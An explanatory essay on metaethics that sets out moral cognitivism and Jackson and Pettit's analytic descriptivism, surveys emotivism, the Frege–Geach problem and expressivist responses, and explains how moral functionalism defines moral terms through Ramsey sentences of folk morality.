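# Moral cognitivism and analytic descriptivism: moral truths that a rational agent may have no reason to work out

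## The position and the three claims it combines

"Breaking this promise for fun is wrong" is a moral sentence. In applied ethics, philosophers ask whether such sentences are correct in particular cases, and in normative ethics they look for general principles behind them. In metaethics, they ask what people are doing when they say such things and what, if anything, people are talking about. McPherson and Plunkett, in *The Nature and Explanatory Ambitions of Metaethics*, define the field by its single aim of explaining how ethical thought and talk fit into reality.

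Moral cognitivism and analytic descriptivism are two metaethical views that fit together. Cognitivists hold that moral sentences are true or false and that moral judgements are beliefs. Analytic descriptivists, chiefly the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, add that one could in principle say what moral sentences state without using moral words, and that this follows from what the moral words mean. With one further claim, about rational agents, the result is an odd-sounding position: there are facts about right and wrong, and a perfectly rational agent might have no reason to work them out. Applied to the promise, the position comes to this:

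- Truth-aptness: the sentence is true or false, and someone who sincerely accepts it believes something.
- Description: the sentence has a truth-condition that one could state without "wrong" or any other moral or evaluative word, and this follows from what "wrong" means.
- Indifference: an agent could know every other fact, reason without a single mistake, and have no use for knowing whether the sentence is true.

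Jackson and Pettit argue for truth-aptness and description. Indifference does not follow from those two claims, because a full description of wrongness might include a tendency to motivate anyone who recognises it. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) report a dispute on this point. Some philosophers see a conceptual link between believing that one ought to do something and being inclined to do it, while others say only that people often do what they believe they ought to do. Jackson and Pettit's definition can accommodate either view.

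If analytic descriptivism is true, the indifferent agent already has everything it needs to work out whether breaking the promise is wrong, because wrongness is nothing over and above the facts it knows. The agent has just never worked it out, much as a person who knows arithmetic may never care to multiply two particular numbers.

### The vocabulary

A proposition is what a sentence states, and its truth-condition is how things must be for it to be true. A property is a way for things to be, such as square, expensive or wrong. English lets anyone turn "is wrong" into "the property of being wrong", so the grammar is little evidence for cognitivism. Jackson and Pettit therefore state the cognitivist claim in terms of how things differ. Houses differ from everything else in some way beyond the fact that people call them "houses", and speakers convey that difference by using the word. Cognitivists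 hold that the same is true of "wrong".

"Cognitivism" without qualification means both that moral sentences have truth-conditions and that moral judgements are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives two examples of views that accept only one of these claims. Fictionalists grant that moral sentences have truth-conditions but deny that people who utter them typically believe them. On their view, speakers use the sentences as a kind of fiction, perhaps to express an intention to act as if they were true. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons hold that moral judgements are beliefs but do not describe the world.

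An analytic truth is one that holds because of what the words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried"; any other truth is synthetic. A claim is a priori if someone could know it without observation or experiment. "Water is H2O" is synthetic, and chemists had to discover it, yet being water and being H2O are the same property. Two expressions can therefore refer to the same property without having the same meaning, and most of the disagreement between the two kinds of moral naturalist concerns that possibility.

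Naturalists in ethics hold that moral facts are natural facts, and non-naturalists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) illustrates what analytic naturalists are committed to by supposing that "good" simply means "pleasurable". "Pleasure is good" would then be analytic and a priori, but "it is good to help others" would still need empirical work to find out whether helping gives pleasure. Synthetic naturalists think that even the general link between the moral and the natural has to be discovered empirically, as the chemical composition of water was. But analytic truths need not be obvious. *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes Jackson comparing the route from descriptive facts to a moral conclusion with a long addition, whose result one can sensibly doubt even though it depends only on arithmetic.

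"Natural" is harder to define. Some philosophers define a natural fact by its causal power, some by the methods people use to investigate it, and some by the words they use to state it. The sense of "descriptive" that analytic descriptivists need concerns only words. A truth-condition is descriptive if a speaker can state it without moral or other evaluative terms. Jackson and Pettit allow that the properties in question may not be of a kind that appears in any natural science. Their definition excludes only properties that nobody could pick out except in ethical terms, such as those that non-naturalists in the tradition of G. E. Moore believe in.

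Even the line between evaluative words and other words is contestable. In an early review of Jackson and Pettit's work, van Roojen (1995) asked whether "rational", "reasonable" and "reason" are evaluative. If they are, the definition must also exclude them, and rival sets of properties can satisfy it more easily. If they are not, a definition that relies on them may not have reduced morality to anything natural. The worry is fair, and it matters more for this position than for most because the indifference claim is itself about rationality and reasons.

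Realism, as Jackson and Pettit use the word, adds to cognitivism the claim that some things actually have the properties that moral words ascribe, for example that needless killing really is wrong. (Many writers also require that the facts be independent of anyone's attitudes.) An error theorist accepts cognitivism but rejects this further claim, holding that "breaking this promise for fun is wrong" ascribes a property that neither this act nor any other has. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), Jackson and Pettit leave room for this possibility when they call moral evaluations expressions of belief "even if these may be massively mistaken".

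The last distinction is between being motivated and having a reason. Someone who judges that she must keep a promise, and then decides that helping a person in need comes first, will ordinarily lose her motivation to keep the promise and become motivated to help instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* starts from a case of this sort. A reason, by contrast, is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and a person can have one without being motivated by it. For example, a smoker with a bad cough has a reason to stop even if he has no desire to. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, distinguishes two debates that share the labels "internalism" and "externalism", one about moral judgement and motivation, the other about how an agent's reasons depend on what already motivates her. Motivational internalism is the view that making a moral judgement necessarily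 brings some motivation to act on it, at least under stated conditions. Moral rationalism is the view that a moral requirement always gives every rational agent a reason to comply. The indifferent agent is a problem for moral rationalists whether or not it makes moral judgements, but for motivational internalists only if it does.

### How the claims come apart

Three claims can be accepted or rejected in eight combinations. Two of these are impossible, because a sentence with a truth-condition is truth-apt, so nobody can accept description while denying truth-aptness. The view closest to doing so is a mixed form of emotivism, on which "lying is wrong" both ascribes some property to lying and expresses the speaker's disapproval. Its defenders call it non-cognitivist because the disapproval comes first and determines which property the speaker ascribes, but that label is disputable.

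Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon accept that moral judgments can be true or false but reject the other two claims. They hold that moral facts are facts about what matters and what people have reason to do, and that no description in natural terms could amount to such a fact. On their view, a rational agent with no use for these facts would be failing to recognize reasons it has.

Peter Railton and Richard Brandt accept truth-aptness and indifference, but not description in the form given above. They propose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "reforming definitions", which identify moral facts with natural facts that need not give everyone a reason. They offer these definitions as improvements on ordinary moral thinking, so they do not claim that the definitions follow from what moral words already mean.

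A simple subjectivist accepts truth-aptness and description but not indifference. On this theory, "this is good" states that the speaker approves of the thing, so the truth-condition mentions only a psychological state. But approval is the kind of state that motivates people, so a speaker could hardly find the truth about what is good, as she uses the word, of no use to her. McPherson and Plunkett use the theory as an illustration and note that most people in the field think it indefensible. Jackson and Pettit give a more defensible example. They describe a philosopher who accepts their whole method of definition but insists that nothing counts as rightness unless believing an act to have it entails wanting the act done. That philosopher may well conclude that nothing is right.

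Indifference can also be held without the other two claims. Rudolf Carnap took "killing is evil" to mean the same as "do not kill", and a command is neither true nor false. On this view, moral sentences have no truth-value for an agent to ignore, but the idea behind indifference still applies, because an agent can understand a command and reason perfectly without obeying it.

R. M. Hare comes closest to rejecting all three claims. He treated moral judgements as prescriptions too, but universal ones, so that anyone who calls an act wrong must, to be consistent, also call every relevantly similar act wrong, whoever does it. This rationally constrains people who already make moral judgements. A further argument is needed to constrain an agent who makes none, which is why Hare only comes close to rejecting all three.

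Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, combines all three claims through his own line of reasoning.

The table lists the main families of views. Expressivists, in the first row, think moral sentences serve mainly to express attitudes such as disapproval or the acceptance of a norm.

| View | True or false? | Descriptive by meaning? | Does anything have moral properties? | Could a faultless reasoner be indifferent? |
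|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | No, or only in a thin sense | No | No, or only in a thin sense | Open |
| Error theory | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes, though on some versions morality implies otherwise |
| Non-naturalism | Yes | No | Yes | No, for Parfit and Scanlon |
| Synthetic naturalism | Yes | No; the link is a discovery | Yes | Yes, on reforming versions |
| Analytic descriptivism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if something fits the definition | Open |

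Error theorists can agree with defenders of indifference about every rational agent and still disagree with them about morality. Richard Joyce argues that moral talk is committed to reasons for everyone, so if natural facts are the only facts and supply no such reasons, there are no moral facts. Defenders of indifference think some agents can ignore certain moral truths, but Joyce would not count those as moral truths. The "open" in the last row is why indifference needs its own argument.

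### What philosophers believe

The best figures on professional opinion come from the PhilPapers Survey of 2020, an online poll weighted towards philosophers who publish in English. The organisers invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The percentages in its *Survey Results* count everyone who accepts or leans towards an answer, and leave out those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

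Cognitivism about moral judgement was supported by 69% of respondents and non-cognitivism by 21% (1,636 answers). Moral realism was supported by 62% and anti-realism by 26% (1,719 answers). Philosophers split almost evenly on moral motivation, with 41% for internalism and 39% for externalism (1,429 answers). PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* lists another 12% as agnostic or undecided and 6% as finding the question too unclear to answer.

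A more detailed question went to fewer people and drew 1,024 answers. Naturalist realism led with 32%, followed by non-naturalism at 27%, constructivism (roughly, the view that moral facts exist but depend on people's attitudes) at 21%, expressivism at 11% and error theory at 5%.

So truth-aptness is the majority view by a wide margin. The survey is much less informative about the other two claims. The "naturalist realism" category includes both analytic and synthetic naturalists, so the results don't show how many philosophers accept description. Analytic descriptivists need the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which 62% accept, but the fact that 26% reject it suggests some resistance to description. The results don't show how many accept indifference either, because the question about internalism concerned motivation. A philosopher could answer "externalism" and still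 believe that every rational agent has reason to keep its promises.

### Where the position comes from

The method behind analytic descriptivism is older than its use in ethics. In 1970 David Lewis showed how to define the terms of a scientific theory all at once, by the roles the theory gives them, and philosophers of mind then defined words such as "pain" and "belief" by their roles in everyday psychology. Jackson sketched a moral counterpart in 1992, and he and Pettit developed it in their 1995 paper, replacing the scientific theory with folk morality, the network of ordinary moral beliefs. Van Roojen took them to have two aims in that paper, to say what moral beliefs are about and to explain how beliefs with that content could be more than accidentally tied to motivation. *Moral Functionalism, Supervenience, and Reductionism*, a short companion piece, followed in the same journal in 1996.

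Jackson stated the view most fully in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), a defence of conceptual analysis whose last chapter is titled "Analytical Descriptivism". Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, treats it as the main ethical example of the "Canberra Plan", a style of philosophy nicknamed after the city where Jackson and Pettit worked. Philosophers who follow the plan collect what people ordinarily say about a thing, then look for whatever in the world best fits what they say.

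Yudkowsky reached a similar view independently in a series of online posts from 2008. He later restated it in the discussion under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. There he prefers "moral cognitivism" to "moral realism", because people also use "realism" for the idea of something transcendent that compels all agents to obey. He thinks moral claims are true in the way logical claims are, because they follow from certain premises, which humans happen to find compelling. He imagines aliens who eat their young. With perfect translation, he argues, they and we would agree about what is moral and what is "babyeating", and would differ only in which of the two moves us. Other participants called this relativism under another name, which he denied.

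Jackson and Pettit start from what speakers share and hope that criticism will bring those speakers to agree on more. They can leave the question of indifference undecided. Indifference is part of Yudkowsky's view because he starts from minds that share almost nothing with ours.

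## Why moral sentences seem to be true or false

If "breaking this promise for fun is wrong" is neither true nor false, it has no truth-condition for Jackson and Pettit to describe, and there is no truth for the indifferent agent to ignore. Its grammar suggests that it is true or false, because "lying is wrong" has the same form as "lying is common". The emotivists of the 1930s thought this grammar was misleading, and their reasons still appeal to people.

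### Emotivism

A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), held that every synthetic proposition is an empirical hypothesis, which people can test against experience. Judgements of value looked like an exception, because they are not true by definition and do not seem to predict anything that anyone will see or hear. Ayer objected to the view that people know moral truths by a special kind of insight, because nobody could then verify them. He also did not think that moral claims reduce to claims about natural facts. He concluded that ethical concepts are "mere pseudo-concepts" (quoted in course notes from the University of Notre Dame).

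Ayer's best-known example, which a Harvard University (2022) lecture handout reproduces, is "You acted wrongly in stealing that money". Ayer thought this states exactly what "You stole that money" states. In his view, "wrongly" adds only what a horrified tone of voice or an exclamation mark would add, and neither of those is true or false. The philosopher Mark Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, compares Ayer's "wrong" with "dammit".

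Emotivists think that a speaker who says stealing is wrong shows her disapproval without stating that she has it, much as someone shows dislike of a play by booing. People often confuse this theory with simple subjectivism, on which the speaker states that she disapproves of stealing.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), reached a similar theory by setting conditions on any account of "good". One condition was that science alone must not be able to verify whether a thing is good. In his words, "Ethics must not be psychology." This rules out defining "good" in terms of what people happen to want or approve of. Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people might agree on every fact about a theft while one opposes it and the other does not. As Allan explains Stevenson's view, such disputes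 end only when people's attitudes agree, even if they still differ in some beliefs.

Few philosophers now accept Ayer's test of meaning, but emotivism has other attractions. Emotivists don't need moral facts beyond the natural ones, and they don't have to find a natural fact for each moral claim to be about. They can also easily explain why people who call an act wrong tend to avoid it. They can still accept that moral judgements have some descriptive content, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, almost all of them do. "Brave", for instance, may describe a person as fearless and also express admiration.

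### The Frege–Geach problem

Emotivism is most convincing for a short moral sentence that someone utters on its own. But people also put moral sentences inside longer ones. In papers of 1960 and 1965, the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that emotivists and their allies could not explain what the sentences mean there. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, discusses Geach's own example:

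1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third contradicts herself. Now suppose that "lying is wrong" means what it does because it is used to express disapproval of lying. A speaker who asserts line 2 expresses that disapproval, but a speaker who asserts line 1 does not, since someone who thinks lying is fine can accept line 1. "Lying is wrong" would then mean different things in the two lines, and the conclusion would not follow. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this with concluding that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because Barclays is a bank. Since Geach's argument is valid, "lying is wrong" must mean the same in both lines, and its meaning cannot simply be the expression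 of disapproval.

The underlying distinction, between a sentence's content and its force, comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. The content of "it is raining" is a way the world might be, and its force is what a speaker does with that content, such as asserting it or asking about it. Someone who says "if it is raining, the match is off" uses the same content without asserting it. Frege used the same reasoning to show that "it is not raining" cannot get its meaning from an act of denial, because someone who says "if it is not raining, we can play" does not deny that it is raining.

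Cognitivists can explain why Geach's argument is valid without adding anything to their theory. "Lying is wrong" has the same truth-condition in lines 1 and 2, so if both lines are true, line 3 must be true as well. For non-cognitivists the argument is a challenge, though not yet a refutation. Hallich identifies three claims that an expressivist has to reconcile with expressivism: the moral word is evaluative in the line the speaker asserts, it has the same meaning in the "if" clause, and the argument is valid.

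R. M. Hare, whose prescriptivism was Geach's original target, offered a possible reply by pointing out that commands can also occur in longer sentences, such as "If there's beer, get me one." But Woods notes that commands, unlike moral sentences, don't work in the "if" clause. "If get me a beer, there's beer" is nonsense, while "if murder is wrong, it's fun" is merely odd.

Hare's second reply influenced the debate more. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" have different truth-conditions, but nobody concludes that "green" changes its meaning between them. Similarly, two moral sentences can express different attitudes while "wrong" makes the same contribution to each. To defend this reply, expressivists need rules that derive the attitudes expressed by complex sentences from those expressed by simple ones. These rules must also explain why some combinations are contradictory.

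### Blackburn and Gibbard

Simon Blackburn's project, which he called "quasi-realism", aimed to start from attitudes alone and justify talking as if moral judgements were true. In 1984 he proposed that line 1 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie. On this account, a person who accepts both premises but not the conclusion has the very combination she disapproves of. Blackburn called such a mind "fractured".

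Van Roojen objected in 1996 that this makes too many arguments valid. If Blackburn is right, line 1 expresses the same attitude as "it is wrong to disapprove of lying and not disapprove of getting your brother to lie". Replacing line 1 with that sentence should therefore leave the argument valid, but it doesn't. Someone who accepts the new premise and still rejects line 3 has an attitude she condemns, but she has not contradicted herself. It is also unclear what is wrong with a fractured mind if its owner doesn't disapprove of it. Woods says he expects to have some inconsistent beliefs and does not loathe himself for it.

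Blackburn's second version, from 1988, avoids van Roojen's objection. A speaker who says "either lying is wrong or stealing is wrong" commits herself to disapproving of at least one of the two, but not to disapproving of either one in particular. The account also covers sentences that are only partly moral. Someone who says "either lying is wrong or it is fun" commits herself to disapproving of lying if she does not believe it is fun.

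Allan Gibbard's account is more systematic. He pairs each possible way the facts might be with a complete plan for what to do and feel. A factual sentence excludes some pairs because of their facts, and a moral sentence excludes others because of their plans. Geach's argument concerns only plans to blame people, which fall into four groups:

| Plan to blame people for lying? | Plan to blame people for getting a brother to lie? | Which premise excludes it? |
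|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | Line 1 |
| No | Yes | Line 2 |
| No | No | Line 2 |

Only the plans in the first group are consistent with both premises, and all of them are consistent with the conclusion. The account also handles mixed sentences, because each pair includes both facts and plans.

This is an elegant model of moral logic, but real people do not have complete plans, so Gibbard still has to say which state of mind each collection of pairs represents. He says the state expressed by "lying is not wrong" is the one that disagrees with the state expressed by "lying is wrong". Schroeder objects that this describes the state Gibbard needs without showing that anyone could be in it. He makes the same objection to other expressivists' accounts of "not".

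### Negation and *Being For*

Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that a "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that lying is wrong", but in only two places in "Jon disapproves of lying". Thinking that lying is not wrong is different from having no view about it, and different again from thinking that people have a duty to lie. The table shows the missing place, along with Schroeder's way of supplying it:

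| Description of Jon | In terms of disapproval | In terms of "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks that lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of lying | Jon is for blaming people for lying |
| Jon does not think that lying is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of lying | Jon is not for blaming people for lying |
| Jon thinks that lying is not wrong | No analysis available | Jon is for not blaming people for lying |
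| Jon thinks that not lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of not lying | Jon is for blaming people for not lying |

Schroeder has a short proof that "whistling is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of anything. If it did, it would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with whistling in order to contradict "whistling is wrong". By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling. Those two things would then be incompatible with each other, so the two sentences would be contradictory. But they aren't, because people may whistle or not as they please.

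Most expressivists therefore bring in a second attitude, tolerance, and say that "whistling is not wrong" expresses tolerance of whistling. Two contradictory beliefs are inconsistent because they are the same attitude towards incompatible contents, but tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes towards the same content. Schroeder thinks expressivists cannot simply assume that these two attitudes are inconsistent, since that is what they were supposed to explain. Expressivists would also need endless new attitudes to account for "and", "or" and every further "not".

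His own solution, developed at length in *Being For* (2008), is to break disapproval into parts. Disapproving of lying is being for blaming people for lying, where "being for" is a general positive attitude that all moral sentences express. Thinking that lying is not wrong is being for not blaming people for lying. These attitudes then clash because their contents do, as beliefs do, provided that it is inconsistent to be for incompatible things. On this account, Geach's argument is valid for the same reason. A person who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion is for three things that nobody could do together: blaming people for lying, blaming them for getting a brother to lie if they are also to blame for lying, and not blaming them for getting a brother to lie.

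The explanation is harder to defend for sentences such as "stealing is wrong or the sky is blue", because it covers them only if ordinary factual sentences also express being for something. Schroeder suggests that believing the sky is blue is being for proceeding as if the sky is blue. By his rule, as Mabrito (2009) explains in a review of the book, "the sky is not blue" then expresses being for *not* proceeding as if the sky is blue. That is too weak, since someone who wants to leave the question open is for the same thing. Schroeder can repair this only by giving each sentence a pair of attitudes, and the resulting theory has trouble with other parts of ordinary language. He is not an expressivist himself and doubts that the benefits outweigh these problems.

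Other philosophers are less pessimistic. Mabrito argues that nobody has properly explained why contradictory beliefs clash either, and that a good explanation might also cover tolerance and disapproval. For instance, if believing something involves aiming at the truth, two beliefs clash when their aims cannot both succeed, and two different attitudes could clash in the same way. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* attributes the difficulty to a hidden structure in "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", which "good" can lack, rather than to expressivism. Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder offer another solution, which draws on an expressivist treatment of "not" itself (University of Amsterdam, 2019). Woods thinks that none of the objections to the older accounts is conclusive and that expressivist semantics has "barely left" its infancy.

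Some expressivists take the easier route of a hybrid theory, on which "murder is wrong" expresses both a belief that murder has some descriptive property and disapproval of whatever has that property. The belief explains the logic of moral sentences, and the disapproval explains their emotional side. This works, but only because hybrid theorists accept that moral sentences express beliefs with truth-conditions, which is most of what cognitivists wanted.

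Geach showed that moral sentences behave in reasoning exactly as they would if they had truth-conditions. Cognitivists can explain this in a sentence, while expressivists have been working on an explanation for more than sixty years. This is good evidence for cognitivism, but it doesn't refute expressivism, and a successful expressivist theory of "not" and "if" would weaken the evidence considerably.

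### When truth is cheap

Expressivists might seem able to avoid this work by appealing to minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to it. On this view, "'Snow is white' is true" amounts to "snow is white", and true sentences share no deeper property. If so, anyone willing to say "lying is wrong" can also say that this is true, including an expressivist.

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, takes this attitude to facts and properties as well. He thinks it is simply true that torturing a pig for pleasure is wrong, whatever anyone thinks or wants, and he sees no further issue about whether moral truths exist. He calls this view minimal moral realism and considers it consistent with expressivism. On this view, expressivists can also accept that moral sentences can be true, so that claim no longer distinguishes cognitivists from their opponents.

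It does not solve Geach's problem, however. Woods adapts an example from James Dreier to show why. Suppose people use "Bob is hiyo" simply to greet Bob. A minimalist can add that "Bob is hiyo" is true whenever Bob is hiyo. But that doesn't help anyone understand "if Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton", because a greeting isn't something that can be supposed. Expressivists have to explain how "wrong" differs from "hiyo", and they can't do so just by calling moral sentences true.

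This is the advantage of stating cognitivism as Jackson and Pettit do, without mentioning truth. The acts people call "wrong" must differ from other acts in some way beyond the label, just as the things people call "houses" must differ from other things, and speakers must use the word to convey that difference. "Hiyo" fails this test, since the people someone greets may have nothing in common except that she greets them. People need not be able to describe the difference in other terms, so followers of Moore can say that "wrong" passes, even though they think only moral words can pick out what wrong acts share.

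The second half of the test matters because Ayer could have agreed that the acts he called wrong had something in common. A person with steady attitudes will disapprove of similar things. If Ayer condemned only cruelty, all the acts he called wrong would be cruel. He had to deny, however, that "wrong" gives the hearer any information about the act. Ordinary experience seems to be against him, since someone who hears that a colleague did something wrong will expect to learn of a lie, an injury or a broken promise. But an emotivist can reply that the hearer is relying on what she knows of the speaker's attitudes, just as she might guess what a friend saw from the way he screamed.

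The test therefore shows what the two sides disagree about, but not which side is right. Jackson and Pettit also argue that moral language helps people who live together to settle competing claims, and that it could hardly do so unless moral words picked out properties that people can recognise, reason about and promote. This is weaker evidence than Geach's argument, because an expressivist can say that communities also benefit from coordinating their attitudes.

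### Cognitivists who reject description

A person can accept that moral judgements are beliefs without accepting that moral words have descriptive definitions. For example, Horgan and Timmons hold that moral beliefs do not describe the world, a view they call "Nondescriptivist Cognitivism". In a 2006 version of the theory, they distinguish two kinds of commitment that a person can have towards the same content, such as that Jon keeps his promise. Someone with an "is-commitment" to this content thinks that Jon keeps his promise, and someone with an "ought-commitment" thinks that he ought to. Horgan and Timmons call both of these beliefs. In their theory, the "ought" is part of how the person is committed to the content and adds nothing to the description of the world.

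This lets Horgan and Timmons keep ordinary talk of moral belief without any moral properties. But the second kind of commitment may not count as belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, representing the world as being some way is arguably part of what makes a state a belief. The theory also inherits the problem with negation. Horgan and Timmons introduce a new kind of commitment for every "not", "and" and "or", and define each by what it is inconsistent with. Schroeder replies that they have listed what an expressivist needs to explain. Horgan and Timmons accept the psychological half of cognitivism, but they are not cognitivists on Jackson and Pettit's test.

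Parfit was a cognitivist in a fuller sense. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he called his position "Non-Realist Cognitivism". He held that some moral claims are true in the strongest sense, and that people could be badly mistaken about them, but that their truth does not depend on how any part of reality is. He thought claims about reasons are like claims in arithmetic. Mathematicians can know that there are infinitely many prime numbers without first finding out whether numbers exist somewhere.

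Parfit's position is not minimalism, because he thought it takes more than minimalists say for a moral sentence to be true. It is not quite the traditional Moorean view either, because he did not think that reality contains special moral elements. It is less clear whether his view passes Jackson and Pettit's test. He could say that wrong acts have in common that people have decisive reasons not to do them, but he would deny that this is a further feature of reality in the way that being a house is. In any case, he accepted everything that Geach's argument supports and still rejected analytic descriptivism, so Jackson and Pettit need a separate argument that moral sentences are descriptive.

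They also need a separate argument to show that anything is wrong, because a valid argument can have false premises. "If Agnes is a witch, her cat is a demon; Agnes is a witch; so her cat is a demon" has the same form as Geach's example, and "witch" means the same in both premises, although there have never been any witches. An error theorist can accept the whole case for truth-aptness and still hold that "wrong", like "witch", applies to nothing. To find out whether any act is wrong, we first have to know what would make an act wrong, and Jackson and Pettit look for the answer in what people already believe about morality.

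## Defining moral terms by their role in folk morality

Jackson and Pettit call their view moral functionalism, after analytic functionalism about the mind. Analytic functionalists hold that mental words get their meaning from folk psychology, a rough theory of the mind that ordinary people share. Someone who understands "pain" knows that injuries usually cause it, that it makes people wince, and that people in pain normally want it to stop. For a functionalist, to be in pain is to be in whatever state has these connections. People can use the word without knowing what that state is, as they did long before anyone knew of nerve fibres.

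This explanation of "pain" is incomplete because "wanting" is also a mental word, and explaining it would soon require others. Moral words depend on each other in the same way. People explain what is right in terms of what is wrong, what one ought to do, or which outcomes are good. Lewis avoids this circularity by defining all the terms of a theory at once, and Jackson and Pettit apply his method to folk morality.

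### Input, internal role and output clauses

Folk morality, on their account, has clauses of three kinds:

- Input clauses go from facts in non-moral terms to moral verdicts. For example, killing is typically wrong, and telling the truth is very often what one ought to do.
- Internal role clauses connect moral claims with each other. One candidate is that an agent ought to do whichever of the available acts is morally best.
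- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with action. People who believe that they ought to stop eating meat, for instance, tend to become vegetarians.

The clauses include words like "typically", "very often" and "tend to", so they allow exceptions. People also dispute particular clauses. Some reject the internal role clause above because the best act can be too much to ask of anyone. Jackson and Pettit point out that these people are rejecting one example and would probably accept another, such as that the best act is always permissible. Jackson and Pettit think it is obvious that there are clauses of each kind, whatever the details.

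They also appeal to how children learn moral words. Parents point to examples of good and bad behaviour and explain what makes them good or bad. Parents also show children how to reason about such matters and what to do once they have decided that something is wrong. A child who has mastered all this seems to know what "wrong" means, and it is hard to say what else there is to learn.

Writing the clauses down is harder than giving examples. One could collect the truisms that people accept about morality, but Robinson warns that some of these, often picked up from religion or popular philosophy, have little influence on how people apply the words. Someone might say that morality is all relative and then condemn a thief. The alternative is to describe cases and ask people what they would call right or wrong. Philosophers usually ask themselves, because they assume that any competent speaker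 is as good a judge as any other, but their own theories may affect their answers. They could ask members of the public instead, but the answers might conflict. Robinson adds that nobody needs to write out the whole theory, since philosophers who use the method mostly want to answer objections to the possibility of doing so.

### From clauses to a definition

Suppose someone has collected the clauses and joined them with "and" into one very long sentence. Jackson and Pettit write this sentence as T(M1, …, Mn), where M1 to Mn are all the moral terms in it. The next step is to replace each moral term, wherever it occurs, with its own variable. The result, T(x1, …, xn), does not yet state anything, because the variables do not stand for anything in particular. Adding "there are properties x1 to xn such that" at the front turns it into a statement that is true or false:

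(∃x1) … (∃xn) T(x1, …, xn)

The symbol "∃" means "there is". This is the Ramsey sentence of folk morality, which takes its name from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains no moral words, and it is true if some properties or other stand in the relations that the clauses describe. If "right" was the first moral term on the list, its definition is:

*a* is right if and only if (∃x1) … (∃xn) [*a* has x1 and T(x1, …, xn)]

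In words, an act is right if it has the property that fills the "right" place in folk morality, and wrong if it has the property that fills the "wrong" place. Jackson and Pettit call this the Ramsey–Carnap–Lewis method. The definitions aren't circular, because no moral term appears after "if and only if".

A tiny theory with only two moral terms, "right" and "wrong", is enough to try the method out:

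1. Returning a lost wallet to its owner is right. (input)
2. Breaking a promise for fun is wrong. (input)
3. No act is both right and wrong. (internal role)
4. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it. (output)

If we replace "right" with x and "wrong" with y, the Ramsey sentence is: there are properties x and y such that returning a lost wallet has x, breaking a promise for fun has y, no act has both, and people who believe that an act has x tend to do it. An act is right if it has x, and wrong if it has y, for some x and y that meet these four conditions.

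To find out which acts are right, one must then look for properties that fit. The table shows how well three candidates fit the "right" place, each paired with a candidate for the "wrong" place.

| "Right" place | "Wrong" place | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law | Forbidden by law | Fits, if finders must return lost property | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
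| Recommended in an old book of manners | Condemned in the same book | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Increases overall happiness | Reduces overall happiness | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The legal properties fail because the law seldom forbids breaking a promise for fun. Suppose the writer of the book of manners recommended returning wallets, condemned breaking promises for fun and never contradicted himself. His recommendations still fail to fit, because hardly anyone today is inclined to do something just because they believe it is in his book. Increasing overall happiness does fit, provided that the person let down by a broken promise loses more happiness than the promise-breaker gains. If these four clauses were the whole of folk morality, increasing overall happiness could fill the "right" place.

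Adding a fifth clause, that it is wrong to punish someone whom the judge knows to be innocent, could change that result. Hanging an innocent man to prevent a riot might increase overall happiness, and it would then have the property in the "right" place even though under the new clause it is wrong. Philosophers have long argued about cases like this, and Jackson and Pettit use how these arguments proceed as evidence for the whole account.

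### The argument from debates about utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Jackson and Pettit observe that critics of utilitarianism attack it on all three kinds of clause. Some raise objections about input clauses, arguing that if utilitarianism is true, nothing is wrong as such with punishing the innocent and nothing justifies giving special weight to one's own children. Others object that people are sometimes allowed to do less than the best, which concerns an internal role clause. Still others raise an objection about an output clause, arguing that nobody could live up to a theory that requires them always to do what they believe is impartially best.

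Utilitarians usually take these objections seriously. They admit that their theory seems to clash with common sense, then argue that, on reflection, the clash disappears or common sense turns out to be mistaken. Experiments could show how popular utilitarianism is but not whether it is true. Jackson and Pettit think utilitarians would win the debate if they answered every objection. Moral functionalism explains why, since utilitarians would then have shown that their theory makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning. The same goes for Kantians and everyone else in the debate.

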